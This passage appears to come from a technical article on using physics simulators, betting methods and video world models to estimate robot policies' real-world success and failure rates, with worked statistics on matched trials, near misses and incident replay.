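For their main experiments, Badithela and colleagues used a Franka Panda arm, about 120 real objects (mostly toy kitchen items) and a physics simulator. They made a 3D model of each object from a single photograph and added more than 2,000 models from an existing collection. They tested two policies. The first had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate, and they tested whether it could handle other objects. The second was π₀, a general-purpose robot policy, which they fine-tuned on seven objects. They scored each attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success), with partial credit in between.

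A robot may succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same start, so a single simulated run predicts a single real one poorly. To match the trials more closely, the researchers gave the simulated and real runs the same random seed and averaged 20 simulated runs from starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one.

These are the results with 60 matched evaluations:

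| Policy | Average real score | Average simulated score | Correlation | Variance of real score | Variance of difference | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four starting positions | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, without the hardest position | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

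For the tomato policy, the variance of the difference is about half that of the real score, which suggests that the number of real evaluations could be cut by nearly half. The actual reduction is smaller because the researchers used confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, which are wider than the usual ones. Each matched evaluation of this policy also averaged the results of five real attempts, so the robot made 300 attempts for 60 evaluations.

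The last row, where π₀ almost always succeeded, matters most for safety. The simulator gave no useful information about the few failures, and adding its results made the estimate less certain.

The correction also assumes that the extra simulated runs use the same mix of objects as the matched trials. In the four-position test, π₀ averaged 0.82 in simulation on the matched objects but 0.77 on the extra ones. The formula therefore gives 0.77 + (0.825 − 0.82), or about 0.78, although the real robot averaged 0.825. If the extra objects are harder than the real ones, this shift is an error in $P_0$ that the matched trials don't correct.

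### Using simulators to place bets

Matched trials aren't always possible, for example when nobody has a simulator that resembles the robot's surroundings. Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, published in April, instead use a bank of simulators to decide how much weight each real trial should get. Before each trial, the method combines the simulators' predictions into an average $m$ with variance $v$, compares $m$ with the current estimate $\tau$, and places a bet of

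$$b = \min\left(1,\ \frac{\lambda\,|m-\tau|}{v}\right)$$

that the result will fall on the same side of $\tau$ as $m$ does. The factor $\lambda$, at most 1, makes the bets more cautious. The final estimate is the average of the real results, each weighted by its bet.

Suppose the current estimate of a robot's placement error is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, the simulators predict 0.36 with a variance of 0.04, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. The bet is 0.5 × 0.06/0.04 = 0.75. If the next trial gives 0.40, which is 0.10 above the current estimate, the bet wins, and an imaginary stake of 1 grows to 1 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 1.075. The method then gives more weight to the simulators that predicted the result best. If the simulators have no predictive value, the stake has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more at the end, so a large gain is evidence that the simulators are informative.

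The bets are large when the estimate is far from the simulators' prediction and small when it is close, so the estimate tends to settle near that prediction. This improves the estimate if the prediction is good and worsens it otherwise.

In the test on a real robot, an arm moved a small bucket to a target 102 mm away 119 times. Mahboob and colleagues used generic probability distributions as their "simulators", not simulations of the arm. Most banks of these distributions gave more accurate estimates than the plain average, but a deliberately biased bank did not help. The evidence is limited because the 90 test sequences were overlapping stretches of 30 trials each, taken from the same 119 trials that supplied the reference value. The experiment also measured placement error rather than a failure rate.

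A follow-up paper, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, August 2026), turns the bets into a confidence interval. The method bets separately against every possible failure rate and rejects a rate once the stake against it has grown 20-fold. For example, if the candidate rate is 30% and the simulators predict 10%, one permitted bet multiplies the stake by 1.3 after each success and by 0.3 after each failure. Twelve successes in a row would multiply the stake by 23 and rule out 30%. If 30% were the true rate, the stake would not grow on average (0.7 × 1.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 1), whatever the simulators predicted.

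Bad simulators therefore widen the interval but don't invalidate it, provided the real trials are independent and come from the conditions of interest. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower on average than those of other methods with a comparable guarantee, and about 32% narrower with 30 trials or fewer. Their tests included a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm.

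### Video models as simulators

A physics simulation needs a model of every object, including its weight and friction. A video world model is a network that instead learns from recordings to predict the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's actions. The policy under test acts on the predicted images as if they came from its cameras, and the loop repeats. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025) found that such a model preserved the ranking of policies but had trouble simulating realistic contact between the robot and objects.

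In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's robotics team compared success rates simulated with a version of its Veo video model with those from more than 1,600 real trials. Eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot attempted five tasks, and people judged whether each 8-second run succeeded. The simulated success rates ranked the policies accurately but were lower than the real ones. In one simulated video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

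Other models err in the opposite direction. Tasks were easier in both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) than in reality, and *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) also reports slightly higher scores in simulation. So no standard correction would work for all video models.

A video model can inflate a robot's success rate by turning a missed grasp into a successful lift. Most training videos show robots succeeding, so they contain few examples of what happens after a mistake. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) added failed attempts from a physics simulator to the training data, then compared simulated and real success rates for three policies on four tasks. The correlation was 0.95, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models.

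The lines they fitted to these results show how large the remaining errors are. If $x$ is the real success rate in percent, the simulated rate is roughly

$$y = 0.76x + 18.4 \ \text{ without the failure data}, \qquad y = 0.82x + 10.5 \ \text{ with it}.$$

For a policy that succeeds 20% of the time on the real machine, the failure data lower the simulated success rate from about 34% to 27%. The correlation rises only from 0.93 to 0.95. A policy that never fails on the real machine would still fail about 7% of the time in simulation, so this simulator couldn't measure failure rates of 1% or lower.

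Simulated failure rates can correlate strongly with real ones and still be wrong, because correlation only measures whether the two rise and fall together. If three policies really fail 1%, 2% and 4% of the time and a simulator gives 11%, 12% and 14%, the correlation is perfect even though every estimate is 10 percentage points too high. The average error is a better measure of how accurate the rates themselves are. *DreamTrue* (2026) reduced it from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points by making its model follow the robot's actions more closely, but it measured the error against a physics simulator rather than a real robot.

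The correlation also depends on how the test is run. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 across six policies, but the researchers gave the model each policy's whole sequence of actions in advance, so the policy never reacted to the predicted images. Those actions can also reveal the result, because a robot that misses a grasp often tries again.

Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *RoboWorld*, ran the policies in a closed loop and found a correlation of 0.99 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies. An AI model scored each video from 0 to 5 for progress. They avoided a pass-or-fail score because it would count an object that vanishes through a fault in the video as the policy's failure. Partial credit makes the ranking fairer, but the result measures progress rather than how often a policy fails.

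Six or eight policies that range from poor to good are fairly easy to rank. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new one that reaches unfamiliar states or exploits a flaw in the video model.

Comparing how often each kind of failure occurs is a stricter test. *PlayWorld* (2026) made this comparison between its video model and the real robot, and found broad agreement for several policies. But it ran only 20 real trials per policy, and a failure mode that occurs in 10% of runs has a 12% chance of never appearing in 20 trials.

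### A failure rate of one in a million

At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶, 50 matched trials have only a 1 in 20,000 chance of including a real failure. The robot and the simulator will almost certainly both succeed every time, so the correction is zero. The calculated standard error then reflects only the simulated runs, and the estimate looks precise. But with 50 agreements, we can conclude at 95% confidence only that the two disagree in less than about 6% of trials, 60,000 times the failure rate being estimated. Showing that they disagree less than once in a million trials would take about 3 million matched trials without a disagreement.

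Betting has the same limit. If the robot never fails, even the largest permitted bet against a failure rate $r$ multiplies the stake by at most $1/(1-r)$ per trial. Growing the stake 20-fold therefore takes at least $t$ trials, where $(1-r)^t = 0.05$, or about $3/r$. This matches the zero-failure bound, and even a perfect simulator doesn't reduce it.

Choosing the real trials deliberately solves part of the problem. The real failure rate has two parts:

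$$p_{\text{real}} = p_{\text{sim}}\,P(\text{real failure}\mid\text{simulated failure}) + (1-p_{\text{sim}})\,P(\text{real failure}\mid\text{simulated success}).$$

Suppose $p_{\text{sim}}$ is 10⁻⁶. A tester can draw 50 failures from the simulator's failure distribution and recreate their conditions with the real machine. If the machine fails in 40 of the 50 trials, the first part of the real rate is about 0.8 × 10⁻⁶. These trials don't measure the second part, which consists of failures the simulator misses. If the machine fails in 1 in 100,000 of the runs that succeed in simulation, the real rate is about 11 times the simulated one.

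DeepMind's team recreated some simulated failures with real props. In one simulated video, the robot was told "Quick, grab the red block!" and touched a person's hand as it reached for the block. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still inside. The robot behaved the same way with the real props. The report gives examples rather than a success rate, so it doesn't show how many of the predicted dangers were false alarms.

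### Near misses

Near misses are much more common than failures, so testers can compare their simulated and real rates with far fewer runs. If a simulator predicts 300 near misses in 100,000 runs and the real machine has 100, the simulator is clearly wrong. If the two numbers agree, the tester still has to get from near misses to failures:

$$p = P(\text{near miss})\;P(\text{failure}\mid\text{near miss}).$$

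If 100,000 runs produce 100 near misses and no failures, the probability that a near miss becomes a failure could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. The failure probability per run could then be as high as 0.001 × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is the same bound that 100,000 runs with no failures give without counting near misses. A lower figure requires other evidence about how often a near miss becomes a failure.

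One option is to extrapolate from how quickly events become rarer as the definition gets stricter. The result can be far off, as the 2018 highway test by O'Kelly and colleagues shows. When they lowered the threshold for time to collision from 0.20 to 0.19 s, the number of events fell 28%, from 1,860 to 1,330 per million runs. If it kept falling by 28% for every hundredth of a second, there would be about 250 events at 0.14 s, but the actual estimate was 12. The extrapolation is about 20 times too high here. If the decline had slowed instead, it would have been too low, and the machine would have looked safer than it is. Part of the error comes from how that simulator measured distance, which is a reason to distrust near-miss scores that nobody has checked against real failures.

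### Comparing components and replaying incidents

Testers can also compare parts of a simulator with their real counterparts, such as simulated camera images with real ones. This needs little recording because each second supplies many images. But similar images don't guarantee similar results. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) notes that good visual quality doesn't ensure success at a task, and that video models can be confident about situations far from their training data. In a small test with a robot that pushes objects, Jeon and colleagues found that two training methods produced believable videos that followed the robot's actions less well.

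A component comparison is more useful if it measures the errors that matter in a closed loop. For the pendulum with a camera, that means checking whether the simulated errors go in the same direction and last as long as the real ones. Even then, the comparison can miss failures caused by interactions between components, such as OpenPilot's crash in sunlight.

Replaying real incidents deals with the failures a simulator misses. Testers rebuild a recorded failure in the simulator and check whether the simulated machine fails too. Together with the recreated simulated failures, this gives a correction for small rates, because both describe the same overlap between real and simulated failures:

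$$p_{\text{real}} = p_{\text{sim}}\times\frac{P(\text{real failure}\mid\text{simulated failure})}{P(\text{simulated failure}\mid\text{real failure})}.$$

If 80% of simulated failures also occur on the real machine and the simulator reproduces 40% of real incidents, the real failure rate is twice the simulated one (0.8 / 0.4 = 2).

A fair sample of incidents is hard to get. At a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per run, collecting 50 failures of the current system would take about 50 million real runs, which would be enough to estimate the rate directly. Before deployment, the incidents have to come from older software or other companies' machines, which may fail in different ways. The replay also has to let other road users react. If they only repeat their recorded movements, a simulated car that brakes earlier than the original did may be hit from behind by a driver who would have slowed down in reality.
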